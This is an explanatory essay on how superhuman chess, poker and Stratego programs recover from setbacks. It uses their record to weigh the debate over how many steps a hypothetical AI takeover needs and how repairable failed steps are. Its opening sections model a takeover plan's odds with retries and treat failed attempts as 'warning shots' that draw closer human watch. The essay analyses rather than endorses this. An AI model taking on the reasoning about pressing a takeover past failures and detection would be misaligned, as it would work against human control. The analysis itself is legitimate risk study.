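# Recovery from setbacks by superhuman game-playing programs, and what it shows about the robustness of plans

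## Why recovery in games bears on plans with many steps

Computer programs play chess, Go and several forms of poker better than any human, and have beaten professional players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. They might win by gathering small advantages and repairing their mistakes, or by following lines of play that work very well but fail badly once one thing goes wrong. The difference matters to people who study games, and it has come up in a dispute about AI takeover, a hypothetical event in which AI systems take control of the world against humans' will.

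Sceptics of AI takeover point to the number of things that would have to go right for the AI. In *The bullseye framework* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal counts four or five extremely difficult steps in a much-discussed scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, including the invention of nanoscale factories. titotal argues that the AI could not settle all such steps in advance by calculation. It would have to experiment, and experiments take time, go wrong and may expose the AI. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* estimates the chance of doom from the first artificial general intelligence (a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans do) by multiplying the probabilities of four conditions, each given the ones before it: 0.35, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. The product is 5.25%, although none of the four conditions looks implausible alone.

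That kind of calculation gives a different result if an agent can repair a failed step. Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), argues that an AI able to finish long tasks at all will be good at such repairs. Unexpected obstacles keep arising, so a system that reaches distant goals must notice each obstacle, understand it, remove or avoid it, and then return to the same goal. His small-scale example is a chess program, which wins however its opponent moves.

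Others have used chess to argue both sides. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a powerful AI to Stockfish, a leading chess program that anybody can predict will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, an amateur player, reports beating Stockfish by starting a queen ahead.

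### Plans and policies

A plan is a sequence of steps fixed in advance, while a policy is a rule that gives a move for every situation, including those that follow a mistake. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman use "strategy" to mean something close to a policy when they describe reinforcement learning (training by reward). The trained system has a rule for choosing each action based on the history of earlier actions.

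A beginner's trap in chess shows the difference between a script and a policy. White brings out the queen and a bishop, aims both at a weak pawn beside the black king, and gives checkmate on the fourth move if Black doesn't defend. Suppose White has memorised the four moves and Black answers the third by pushing a pawn that blocks the queen's path and attacks her. The fourth memorised move is now illegal, and the script contains nothing about saving the queen. A player with a policy looks at the board, retreats the queen and continues from a slightly worse position.

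Early AI research on planning mostly concerned scripted plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that researchers assumed conditions would not change before the plan began, and often that nobody else would act. The second assumption is false in a board game, because the opponent also moves.

Soares objects that a plan with a branch for every contingency would be too big, in a passage that commenters quote in the LessWrong discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. Someone planning a series of biological experiments would need a branch for each possible result, then more branches from each of those. Chess has the same problem, with far more possible positions than any computer could list. But one commenter saw no reason why a system could not work out the best action at each point in time, as events unfold. Chess programs do this by searching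 from the current position on every turn. A program may reuse some earlier calculations to save time, but it doesn't have to follow the line it expected a move ago, and after a blunder it searches from the damaged position as it would from any other.

So a policy makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a rule that gives a move in every situation may give bad moves in some of them. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish beats every human without understanding every position better than every human does. A program also usually has to repair a mistake using the same judgement that produced it. And its policy covers only situations that the program can represent. Another commenter on Soares's post observed that a chess program will do nothing to stop a person who flips over the board.

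### Ten steps, with and without repair

The value of repair is easy to work out in a simple case. Take ten steps, and let each attempt at a step succeed with probability 0.9. A failed attempt ends the whole undertaking with probability *f*. Otherwise the agent tries the same step again. Write *P* for the chance that the agent eventually gets through a step. Either the first attempt works, or it fails harmlessly and the agent stands exactly where it stood before, so

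*P* = 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *f*) × *P*, which gives *P* = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1*f*).

The chance of completing all ten steps is *P* to the tenth power. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for harder steps, where an attempt succeeds half the time.

| Chance *f* that a failure is fatal | One step (0.9 per attempt) | Ten steps (0.9 per attempt) | Ten steps (0.5 per attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
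| 1 | 0.900 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.58 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

Lowering *f* has much the same effect as shortening the plan. At *f* = 0.1, ten steps are about as likely to succeed as a single step that allows no second try. The two sides can therefore agree on how many steps a takeover needs and how hard each one is, and still disagree widely about its chance of success. The last column also lends the sceptics some support. If the steps are as difficult as titotal believes, the chance of success is below 2% even with a fair capacity for repair (*f* = 0.5).

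The calculation rests on three assumptions, none of them safe.

Multiplying a separate probability for each step treats the steps as independent. *The multiple stage fallacy* reproduces Yudkowsky's warning against this. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, or less than 2% overall. After Trump had cleared four, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky's main point was that each probability must be conditional on clearing the earlier hurdles, since clearing four is evidence about a candidate's chances at the fifth. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds his remark that a forecaster who refuses to assign high probabilities can push the apparent chance of anything towards zero by listing more stages.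 *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) applies the criticism to AI takeover and holds that the method gives systematically low answers.

Dependence between attempts can also hurt the agent. If an attempt failed because the agent misunderstood something, the next may well fail for the same reason, and then the formula overstates how much repetition helps.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can retry each step without limit. With *f* = 0.1, allowing only one retry per step makes little difference if each try succeeds 90% of the time, since the chance of completing all ten steps falls from 0.90 to 0.83. If each try succeeds half the time, the chance falls from 0.39 to 0.04.

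Finally, the formula includes no penalty for delay. In titotal's account the penalty is large, because a failed attempt serves as a "warning shot", after which people watch more closely and make the next attempt harder. The model could include this by having *f* rise, and the chance of success per attempt fall, with every failure.

Evidence from games applies directly only to *f* in games, and even there the fit is loose. A chess player who errs cannot retry the move and must find another way forward from a worse position, so *f* stands for the chance that a mistake cannot be repaired. That chance depends on the size of the mistake, the opponent's ability to punish it, and how well the program plays afterwards.

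### The games and the programs

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which two players take turns, both see the whole board, and chance plays no part. A chess player with the worse position can still aim for a draw, which is worth half a point. In Go, the players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Poker adds hidden cards and luck, so the money won or lost on a hand doesn't reliably show whether the decisions were good. Programs have played it against one opponent and against five at once. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete in real time, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. StarCraft II is also played in real time with most of the map hidden. In its standard form, two players each run an economy and an army.

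How long a setback lasts depends on the game. A captured chess piece is gone, unless a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes a new one. A poker player gets new cards with each hand. In Dota 2, a dead character comes back after a wait, and a StarCraft player who has lost an army can build another if their economy survives.

A setback is a change for the worse in a player's real chances, which is not the same as a loss of material. Barak and Edelman mention the queen sacrifice, in which a program gives up its strongest piece because it has a good answer to every reply, so it may be winning despite being a queen down. Programs judge a position by computing an evaluation, an estimate of how good the position is for one side. Chess programs traditionally give it in pawns (a queen is worth about nine), and Go programs give it in points or as a probability of winning. The estimate can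 be wrong, so a setback may occur without any change in the evaluation.

Most programs examine possible continuations before choosing a move. Many use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of these continuations. On each pass, it follows the moves that look most promising so far, with some allowance for moves it has seldom tried, until it reaches a new position. It evaluates that position and uses the result to update the average evaluation of every move on the path. After thousands of passes, it usually plays the move it has explored most. Stockfish instead assumes that each side makes its best reply, and it discards branches that cannot affect the choice.

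The evaluation often comes from self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind revealed in 2017, learned chess without human games. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports that it decisively beat Stockfish after less than 24 hours of training spread over many processors. Self-play matters for recovery because the program practises mainly on positions that its own copies bring about, and may have little experience of positions that only a very different player, or a very odd mistake, would produce.

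Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score, with a draw counting as half. A player rated *d* points below the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), which is about 0.09 for a deficit of 400 points and about 0.01 for 800. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives Stockfish a rating of about 3700 and the human record as 2882, which makes Stockfish roughly a 100-to-1 favourite against the best human player in history. For an amateur rated about 1100, titotal calculated a chance of 1 in 1.3 million against a slightly older version rated 3549, but added that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large.

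When a program is this much stronger than its human opponent, an ordinary game reveals little about recovery, because the human seldom gets the program into trouble. Games with odds, or a handicap, avoid this problem by starting the stronger side at a disadvantage, such as a missing knight in chess or extra opposing stones in Go.

### Telling robust play from brittle play

Results from bad positions are the most direct evidence of a program's robustness. A robust program's results should worsen gradually as the starting position gets worse, while a brittle program would do well up to some point and then collapse. The results also depend on the opponent's strength. A program that wins a lost position against a much weaker player may have won because of that player's blunders, so the win is weak evidence of how the program would do against an equal opponent. Results against weaker opponents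 are still informative, but they measure something different from results against equal ones.

A good average can also hide a rare but complete failure. Suppose a program plays disastrously in one position out of a million. This will almost never matter against opponents who don't know about the position, but an opponent who finds it and can steer the game there will win repeatedly. Games against opponents who search for weaknesses can therefore reveal failures that thousands of ordinary games may miss. They also bear on the independence assumption, because if the same trick keeps working, the program's failures share a cause and another attempt will not help.

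Recovery also depends on whether the program's evaluation drops when its real chances do. If the program still rates a lost position as won, its evaluation won't steer it towards complications or towards defending the point under attack. Researchers can check this by comparing the evaluation at each move with a deeper search or with the game's result. An evaluation that falls soon after the mistake leaves time for a repair, but choosing afresh at every turn won't help if the evaluation falls only when the loss is a few moves away.

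## What game theory and poker bots show about play after a mistake

Game theory defines perfect play exactly, but the definition doesn't help a player choose a move in a lost position. In a game of perfect information such as chess, every position has a value, the best result a player can force however well the opponent replies. Minimax, the standard rule for finding that value, scores each move by the worst result that can follow from it and picks the move with the highest score. In a lost position, every move can lead to a loss, so every move gets the same score as resigning.

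Suppose White has a lost position and is choosing between two moves. After move A, only one of Black's thirty legal replies wins, and the other twenty-nine allow a draw. After move B, twenty-nine of the thirty replies win and one allows a draw. Minimax ranks A and B equally because Black has a winning reply to each. But if Black is a human who finds the winning reply to A 70% of the time, A saves the game 30% of the time. B almost never saves it, since Black would have to choose the one wrong reply out of thirty.

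White may also get more than one chance. If Black finds the winning reply, White is still losing but can look for another move like A. The table gives the chance that at least one such move works, assuming the attempts are independent.

| How often Black finds the only winning reply | One test | Five tests | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

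In the ten-step calculation above, *f* was the chance that a failure is fatal. For the same program in the same lost position, *f* is 0.03 against the weakest of these opponents and 0.90 against the strongest, if the program can set ten tests. These figures again assume that the tests are independent, which is generous because similar traps tend to fail together. Many lost positions also offer no tests.

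Real chess programs use evaluations that rank losing moves, but a move that keeps more material isn't always the hardest for a human to answer. Some programs choose among losing moves by searching with a model of an opponent who can make mistakes.

### What an equilibrium leaves open

The usual definition of good play in games with hidden information is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The definition depends only on the results that the strategies produce together, so it barely restricts moves in situations that the strategies never reach.

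In some chess positions, White can either force a draw at once or play on, but playing on is a mistake because it gives Black a winning move. Suppose White's strategy is to take the draw, and Black's strategy is to agree to a draw if White plays on. White can't gain by playing on, since the game would still be drawn. Black can't gain by changing the response, since White never plays on. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium, even though Black's would give up a win after White's mistake. They would still form an equilibrium if White's strategy also included resigning after playing on by accident.

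The economist Reinhard Selten proposed two repairs. The first, subgame perfection, from 1965, requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point where a new game could begin, including points that only a mistake would reach. Black must then play the winning move. In a game of perfect information, one can find such strategies by working backwards from the final positions, and a chess program that searches afresh at every turn does this approximately. But subgame perfection rules out little in poker, because a subgame in Selten's sense has to start when the player to move knows exactly where the game stands, and after the deal the opponent's cards are hidden.

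Trembling-hand perfection, a concept from 1975, handles hidden information by assuming that every player has a small chance of making each possible move by accident. Play can therefore reach every situation, and the strategies must make sense in all of them. The strategies that remain as the chance of an accident shrinks towards zero are trembling-hand perfect.

Slips can break the tie between A and B. If Black has a small chance of slipping, and a slip is equally likely to produce any of the thirty replies, A is twenty-nine times as likely as B to save White, so White should play A. But the definition doesn't require slips to be equally likely, so one can justify B by assuming that Black is especially prone to the one error that would save White after B. The refinement rules out absurd play after a mistake, but a player who wants the best practical chance still has to know which mistakes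 this opponent tends to make.

Programs that compute equilibria also have a practical reason to ignore strange situations, because analysing them takes time. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro builds its search tree by letting one side explore unusual moves while the other follows its current strategy, and the two sides take turns exploring. The search covers what happens when one side departs from its strategy, but not when both do, because those situations don't affect the equilibrium. If both sides do depart from their strategies, Obscuro relies on the new search it runs at its next turn.

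### Learning poker from regret

Most of the research concerns heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in three stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player may fold (give up the hand and the money already bet), match the opponent's bet, or raise it by any amount up to the chips in front of them. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Professionals regard 50 mbb per hand as a sizeable advantage, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

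The main method for computing strategies is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program plays against itself many times, starting from more or less random play. At each decision it calculates how much better it would have done by always choosing a given action there, and adds the difference to a running total called the regret for that action. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the totals are 0 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising, it calls three times in four and raises once in four. The strategy can change a lot from round to round, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

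CFR weights each decision by how likely the cards and the opponent's actions are to lead there, leaving out the probability of the player's own actions. This "counterfactual" weighting matters for recovery because the program keeps learning how to continue after a bet that it would almost never make itself. It learns much less about positions that require a mistake by the opponent, because its opponent in training is a copy that stops making the mistake.

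No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for CFR to visit. Programmers have usually solved a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction, which treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few sizes of bet. The resulting strategy, known as a blueprint, is a policy, but in many real situations the action it gives was calculated for a different situation that the abstraction treats as equivalent. If the blueprint covers a bet of $100 and the opponent bets $101, the program responds as if the bet had been $100.

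### Repairing a strategy in the middle of a hand

Unlike a chess program, a poker program has to take into account how the current position arose when it searches from there. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a small game called Coin Toss.

One player, the seller, sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails, then chooses to sell it or play. Selling earns the seller $0.50 on average if the coin shows heads and loses $0.50 on average if it shows tails. If the seller plays, the other player guesses the side. A correct guess costs the seller $1 and a wrong guess earns the seller $1. The guesser's best strategy is to say heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. A seller with heads then makes $0.50 on average by either selling or playing, and a seller with tails loses $0.50 by either, so the seller's overall average is zero.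 If the two selling prices were swapped, the guesser's best strategy would become 75% heads and 25% tails. The rules and payoffs of the guessing would be the same, but the best way to guess depends on what the seller could have earned by selling.

Suppose the guesser starts with a poor blueprint, guessing heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and forfeiting the rest of the time, which is never a good idea. A seller who knows this can make $0.50 on average. The simplest repair is to assume that the seller has also followed the blueprint and work out the best response. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint seller plays three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails, so a seller who plays holds heads 60% of the time, and the guesser should always guess heads. But the real seller doesn't have to follow the blueprint. A seller who sells heads and plays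 only with tails now makes $0.75 on average, so the repair has made the guesser's strategy worse.

| The guesser's strategy | Most the seller can average |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | $0.50 |
| Simple repair (always heads) | $0.75 |
| A safe repair (62.5% heads, 37.5% tails) | $0.375 |
| Best strategy (25% heads, 75% tails) | $0 |

A safe repair has to meet a stricter condition. Before solving the rest of the hand, the program adds an imaginary choice that lets the opponent stop there and collect what their private cards would have earned against the blueprint. A new strategy fails if it makes continuing worth more than this payment for any private cards the opponent could hold. A strategy that passes is no more exploitable than the blueprint, meaning that it loses no more, compared with equilibrium play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. It isn't necessarily much better, though. One basic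 version of the method may keep the pointless forfeits, because they don't violate the condition.

Brown and Sandholm improve on this by counting what they call gifts. In Coin Toss, a seller holding heads expects $0 from playing against the blueprint but could have sold for $0.50, so playing gives the guesser a gift of $0.50. The guesser can then be a little weaker against heads, and so stronger against tails, as long as playing with heads remains no better than selling.

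The same machinery deals with an unplanned bet. When the opponent bets an amount missing from the blueprint, the program

1. sets up the rest of the hand from that bet onwards, including every private hand the opponent might hold;
2. estimates what each of those hands would have been worth if the opponent had kept to the planned bets, and uses that as the payment for declining to continue;
3. solves this smaller game while the opponent waits, and acts on the solution;
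4. adds the solution to its blueprint, and repeats the process if another unplanned bet follows.

This is called nested subgame solving. Its guarantee is looser because it relies on estimated values. Brown and Sandholm prove that, under some conditions, the program's exploitability is at most that of the best strategy obtainable by changing only the repaired parts, plus 2Δ, where Δ is the largest error in the estimates. Good estimates are easier to get than good strategies. In one test, an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game gave one side a strategy that lost 112 mbb to its worst opponent, but the abstraction's estimate of the whole game's value was 35 mbb, close to the true figure of about 37.

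One experiment measured the benefit of nested solving in a shortened form of hold'em. The first player could bet half the pot, three-quarters of it or all of it, but the second player's blueprint left out the three-quarters bet. With the best earlier method, which treated the unplanned bet as the nearest planned one, the second player's exploitability was 1,465 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. With nested solving, it was 119.

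In another of their experiments, on a larger version of the same game with a fairly good blueprint, repair without the safety condition raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb, while the best method with the condition lowered it to about 9. The method without the condition did well in most of the other tests, so its failures were hard to predict. A program that recalculates after every surprise may therefore do worse than one that keeps its old strategy, if it misjudges how the surprise came about.

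### The matches against professionals

Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm built with these methods, played four leading specialists in January 2017. It won 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands over 20 days and 120,000 hands, and the humans split $200,000 according to their results. Libratus followed its blueprint in the first two betting rounds. When it reached the third, it computed a strategy for the rest of the hand, then recomputed it after every later bet by its opponent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it made aggressive "overbets" that top players did not use at the time.

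Libratus also repaired its blueprint between sessions, as its developers described in *Science* in 2018. The professionals spent the days looking for bet sizes that the program handled badly. Overnight, a separate part of the system took bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from the planned ones, computed proper responses, and added them to the blueprint. This recovery was useful but slow, and it couldn't save a hand that was already going wrong. It worked because the opponents' discoveries cost a limited amount of money each day while a supercomputer computed the responses.

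DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) goes further towards deciding afresh. At every decision, without a complete blueprint, it solves the next few actions and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth beyond them. Between decisions it keeps only the probability that it holds each hand, given how it has played, and a limit on how much the opponent should be able to earn with each hand. Every calculation starts from the real bets and cards, so it doesn't need to convert an unusual bet into a familiar one.

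Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack's network on millions of random situations, with random pots and random beliefs about what each player might hold. They deliberately included beliefs that good play would not produce, so its training covered positions well outside those that two good players reach. They also proved that DeepStack's exploitability would be small if the network's errors were small and the program calculated for long enough. However, the version that played considered only a few bet sizes to save time, so the proof does not apply to it.

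Thirty-three professionals played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won 492 mbb per hand. Luck makes such figures very uncertain, and the margin of error here was 220. The researchers reduced it with AIVAT, a method that subtracts an estimate of how much the cards and the program's own random choices changed its expected winnings. This removes much of the noise and keeps the average correct. The adjusted figure was 486, with a margin of 40. Individual results changed a lot. Martin Sturc, who finished first among the humans, won 515 mbb per hand in chips, but after the adjustment DeepStack was slightly ahead of him, by 70 with a margin of 119. Only eleven players finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, and DeepStack's adjusted win rate against those eleven was 394.

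The theory is weaker with more than two players, because an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its player anything. If several players each follow a different equilibrium, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, still played six-player hold'em successfully. According to its developers' 2019 article in *Science*, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a group of thirteen, and won 48 mbb per hand after AIVAT, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which won 32 mbb per hand with a standard error of 15. Both estimates are only about two standard errors above zero, so the evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for the two-player programs.

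### Large weaknesses behind good results

Before these matches, researchers usually tested a poker program by playing it against other programs. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs beat one another by less than 24 mbb per hand. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) showed that little could be learned from such results.

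Local best response is an attacker that is given the program's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand. After every action by the program, it updates the likelihood of all 1,326 private hands. It then makes whichever bet, call or fold would earn the most if nobody bet again. This is a crude way to play, but it is legal, so the strongest possible opponent would win at least as much. The attacker's winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

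The next table shows the attacker's highest winnings among the settings that Moravčík and colleagues compare.

| Program | Attacker's winnings, mbb per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | 2,403 |
| A player who always folds | 750 |
| DeepStack | −383 |

Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 competition, but against this attacker each would have lost far less by folding every hand. Slumbot was more exploitable than Act1, even though it had beaten Act1 in direct play.

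Most of the damage to the competition programs came from grouping hands together. The attacker won 3,852 mbb from Hyperborean using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, all of which the program had planned for. Full Cards is a better example of a brittle plan, because its strategy worked very well until the opponent used a bet size it hadn't planned for. Lisý and Bowling tested this very large program because it distinguishes every hand but plans for only pot-sized and all-in bets. The best possible attack wins just 90 mbb per hand when limited to those sizes, but an attacker that can use others wins at least 2,403.

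DeepStack's result is much better, but, as Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the program has no large weakness. Against Full Cards with the planned bets, the attacker lost 536 mbb per hand even though a perfect attack would have won 90, so the method can miss a real weakness. The test is still harsher than a match, because the attacker has access to the program's strategy. An opponent without that access would have to find the weakness by experiment, as researchers did when they trained adversarial policies against Go programs.

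Exploitability also measures more than recovery. It counts everything an ideal opponent could win, including money lost through bad calls that followed no setback. And a strategy can have an exploitability of zero but contain terrible instructions for situations it never enters. Still, the figures show that a program's response to an unplanned bet can be far worse than its record suggests, and that solving the new situation properly removes much of the problem.

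### Gifts, and the price of safety

Near-equilibrium play is safe, but it can win much less than it could against a predictable opponent. Ganzfried's *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) criticizes equilibrium play in general for not using what a player has observed of an opponent's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. As Moravčík and colleagues observe, this strategy only ties, on average, with an opponent who almost always plays rock. Playing paper every time would win more, but it would lose badly if the opponent had been playing rock as a trap and switched to scissors.

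Ganzfried and Sandholm studied how to avoid that risk in "Safe Opponent Exploitation" (journal version, 2015). They define a gift as a mistake that lowers the opponent's expected result even against equilibrium play. Their program keeps a running total of the value of the gifts it has received. It may depart from equilibrium to exploit the opponent's habits, but it can risk no more than that total. If it loses the whole amount, it returns to equilibrium play. Its expected result over the whole match is therefore never below the value of the game.

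The account has to record expected gains rather than chips won. A player who gets lucky cards may be far ahead without having received any gift, and a player who gambled those winnings could finish below the guaranteed value on average. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice does equally well against the equilibrium strategy, so there are no gifts and no completely safe way to exploit an opponent.

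This approach has had limited success in large games. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that it has worked in small games where researchers usually knew the equilibrium in advance, which they don't for no-limit hold'em. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* describes a search method that can shift gradually between caution and exploitation, and *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a different definition of safety for programs that adapt during play. Ganzfried still describes the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information as "quite limited". The famous poker victories are therefore mainly evidence that a program can avoid giving much away while its opponents make costly errors. They are weaker evidence that a program can lead an opponent into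 error, which a player in a lost position needs to do.

That player has an easier task in one respect. A lost chess position already has the worst value in the game, so any attempt to exploit the opponent is safe by definition, and White can play move A without having received a gift first. A poker player who is behind in a hand usually still has chips to lose, and a desperate bluff may turn a small loss into a large one. But the poker player can also fold, accept the loss so far and start again with new cards, an option that has no equivalent in chess.

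### What resetting the stacks removes

Starting again was unusually easy in these matches. In the DeepStack match, both players' stacks (the chips they have available to bet) went back to 200 big blinds after every hand, a format that researchers call Doyle's Game, after the professional Doyle Brunson. Libratus and Pluribus also played with stacks that returned to a fixed size. Researchers like this format because every hand is then a separate sample of the same game, and tens of thousands of samples give a usable average.

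But it also means that a loss in one hand did not affect a program's chances in the next. In a tournament, a player who has lost half their chips can win less from a good hand and is closer to elimination. In a simple model, a player wins each one-chip bet with probability 0.55 and keeps playing against an opponent with unlimited money. A player who starts with ten chips goes broke with probability (0.45/0.55)^10, or about 13%. For a player who starts with five, the probability is about 37%. An early loss of five chips therefore almost triples the chance of ruin, even though the player is just as skilful.

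None of the three programs had to deal with this, so their win rates don't show whether they would have protected a short stack sensibly, or whether bad luck early on would have led to further losses. The setbacks they did face lasted only for the rest of one hand, which is at most four rounds of betting, unless the humans discovered a weakness they could use again in every later hand. Libratus's overnight repairs were meant to limit that damage.

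### Games with hidden information in which losses last

Recent programs have reached superhuman strength in games where setbacks have lasting effects. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn the identity of an enemy piece only in battle, and captured pieces don't come back. Good play also requires a lot of gambling. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), about the earlier program DeepNash, describes how an older and much weaker program sometimes beat it by attacking early with a strong piece. The attack usually failed, but it occasionally won enough material to decide the game, and even exact equilibrium play might not prevent every such loss.

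Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, tested their program Ataraxos in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games took three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly, and a bonus for each win gave him a reason to try. Twenty games against one expert are a much smaller search for weaknesses than the local best response attack on poker programs, but they were a harder test of robustness than DeepNash faced in 2022, when its online opponents didn't know they were playing a program.

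Players who watched Ataraxos said that it fought harder than humans when behind, stalling and harassing the opponent's pieces to slow their progress, and that it was better than humans at turning unfavourable positions into wins or draws. These are impressions rather than counts of saved games, and the program's opponents were weaker than it was. But the comments do concern lasting setbacks, and they suggest that a program can learn stubborn defence from self-play, without anyone programming a special mode for bad positions.

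Obscuro changes how it chooses moves when its prospects get worse. It normally randomizes its moves so that the opponent can't predict them, but only if its new strategy guarantees at least as much as it had calculated was possible before the turn. Otherwise, it plays the move to which it gives the highest probability. Zhang and Sandholm report that limiting randomness in this way significantly affected its results. Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program, and they report that it also outplayed the top-ranked human.

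Superhuman programs can still lose many such games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, present a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, so the humans won about a quarter of the games in the first match and over a third in the second.

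Ataraxos also shows a risk of recalculating at every turn. Before each move it estimates what the hidden pieces are, plays out possible continuations against a copy of itself, and uses the results to adjust its learned policy. A penalty keeps the adjusted policy close to the original. With this penalty, search raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the part of the penalty that ties the search to the learned policy, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the program's rating without search. The unrestrained search had found moves that exploited quirks in the program's own copy but failed against other opponents.

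## How chess engines ordinarily win, and what mistakes they make

A chess program that loses a pawn has to play the rest of the game without it, whereas a poker program gets new cards with each hand. The chess program's chances of recovery depend partly on how it normally gets ahead. A program that slightly outplays its opponent on every move can recover gradually, but one that wins through a few decisive moves has to wait until the opponent allows one.

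### A lead that builds up move by move

As a made-up example, suppose the stronger side's lead grows by an average of 0.1 pawns a move, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that many single moves lose ground. After 40 moves the expected gain is 4 pawns. Ups and downs partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of moves, to about 3.2 pawns. If the stronger side starts three pawns behind, it will therefore finish one pawn ahead on average, give or take 3.2. The table shows the chance that it is ahead at the end.

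| Start | After 10 moves | After 40 moves | After 80 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Three pawns behind | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Eight pawns behind | under 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In this model, the chance of recovery falls gradually as the setback gets bigger, and a long game helps the stronger side. Real chess differs from the model in ways that affect recovery.

A small lead often isn't enough to win. If any final lead under 1.5 pawns counts as a draw, the stronger side that starts three pawns behind and plays 40 moves wins 44% of the time, draws 35% and loses 21%, compared with 38% losses if there were no draws. Draws help whichever side is behind, and that may also be the human.

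Time doesn't always help the stronger side either, because its opponent's material lead becomes more valuable as pieces come off the board. A player with an extra rook is happy to exchange everything else, since a king and rook can force checkmate against a bare king. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, notes that in Stockfish's statistics the same evaluation in pawns goes with different rates of wins, draws and losses depending on the material left. Park also cites work by Regan and Haworth, who found that players make larger errors the further behind they are. A lead can therefore grow because the player behind makes larger errors, whereas in the model the stronger side gains at the same rate whether it is ahead or behind.

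The model also implies that blunders should almost never happen. A three-pawn swing on one move would be about six standard deviations from the average, yet such swings happen even between the best engines. Strictly speaking, chess has no small gains, because every position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. A player who loses from a drawn position must therefore have made at least one move that changed the result. An edge of half a pawn is better understood as a sign that such a mistake has become more likely.

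### Engines against engines

AlphaZero's developers reported in *Science* in 2018 that it had won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, drawn 839 and lost 6. It won about 26 times as often as it lost, but its overall score was only 57%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 50 points. In most games, any edge it gained was not enough to win.

Drawn games do little to show which engine is better, so the organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) stopped starting from balanced positions. According to the African Chess Confederation, engines had become so good that only openings heavily biased towards one side could separate them. In the 100-game Superfinal, the two finalists play each opening twice, swapping sides. The engine on the worse side therefore begins with a setback, against an opponent about as strong as itself.

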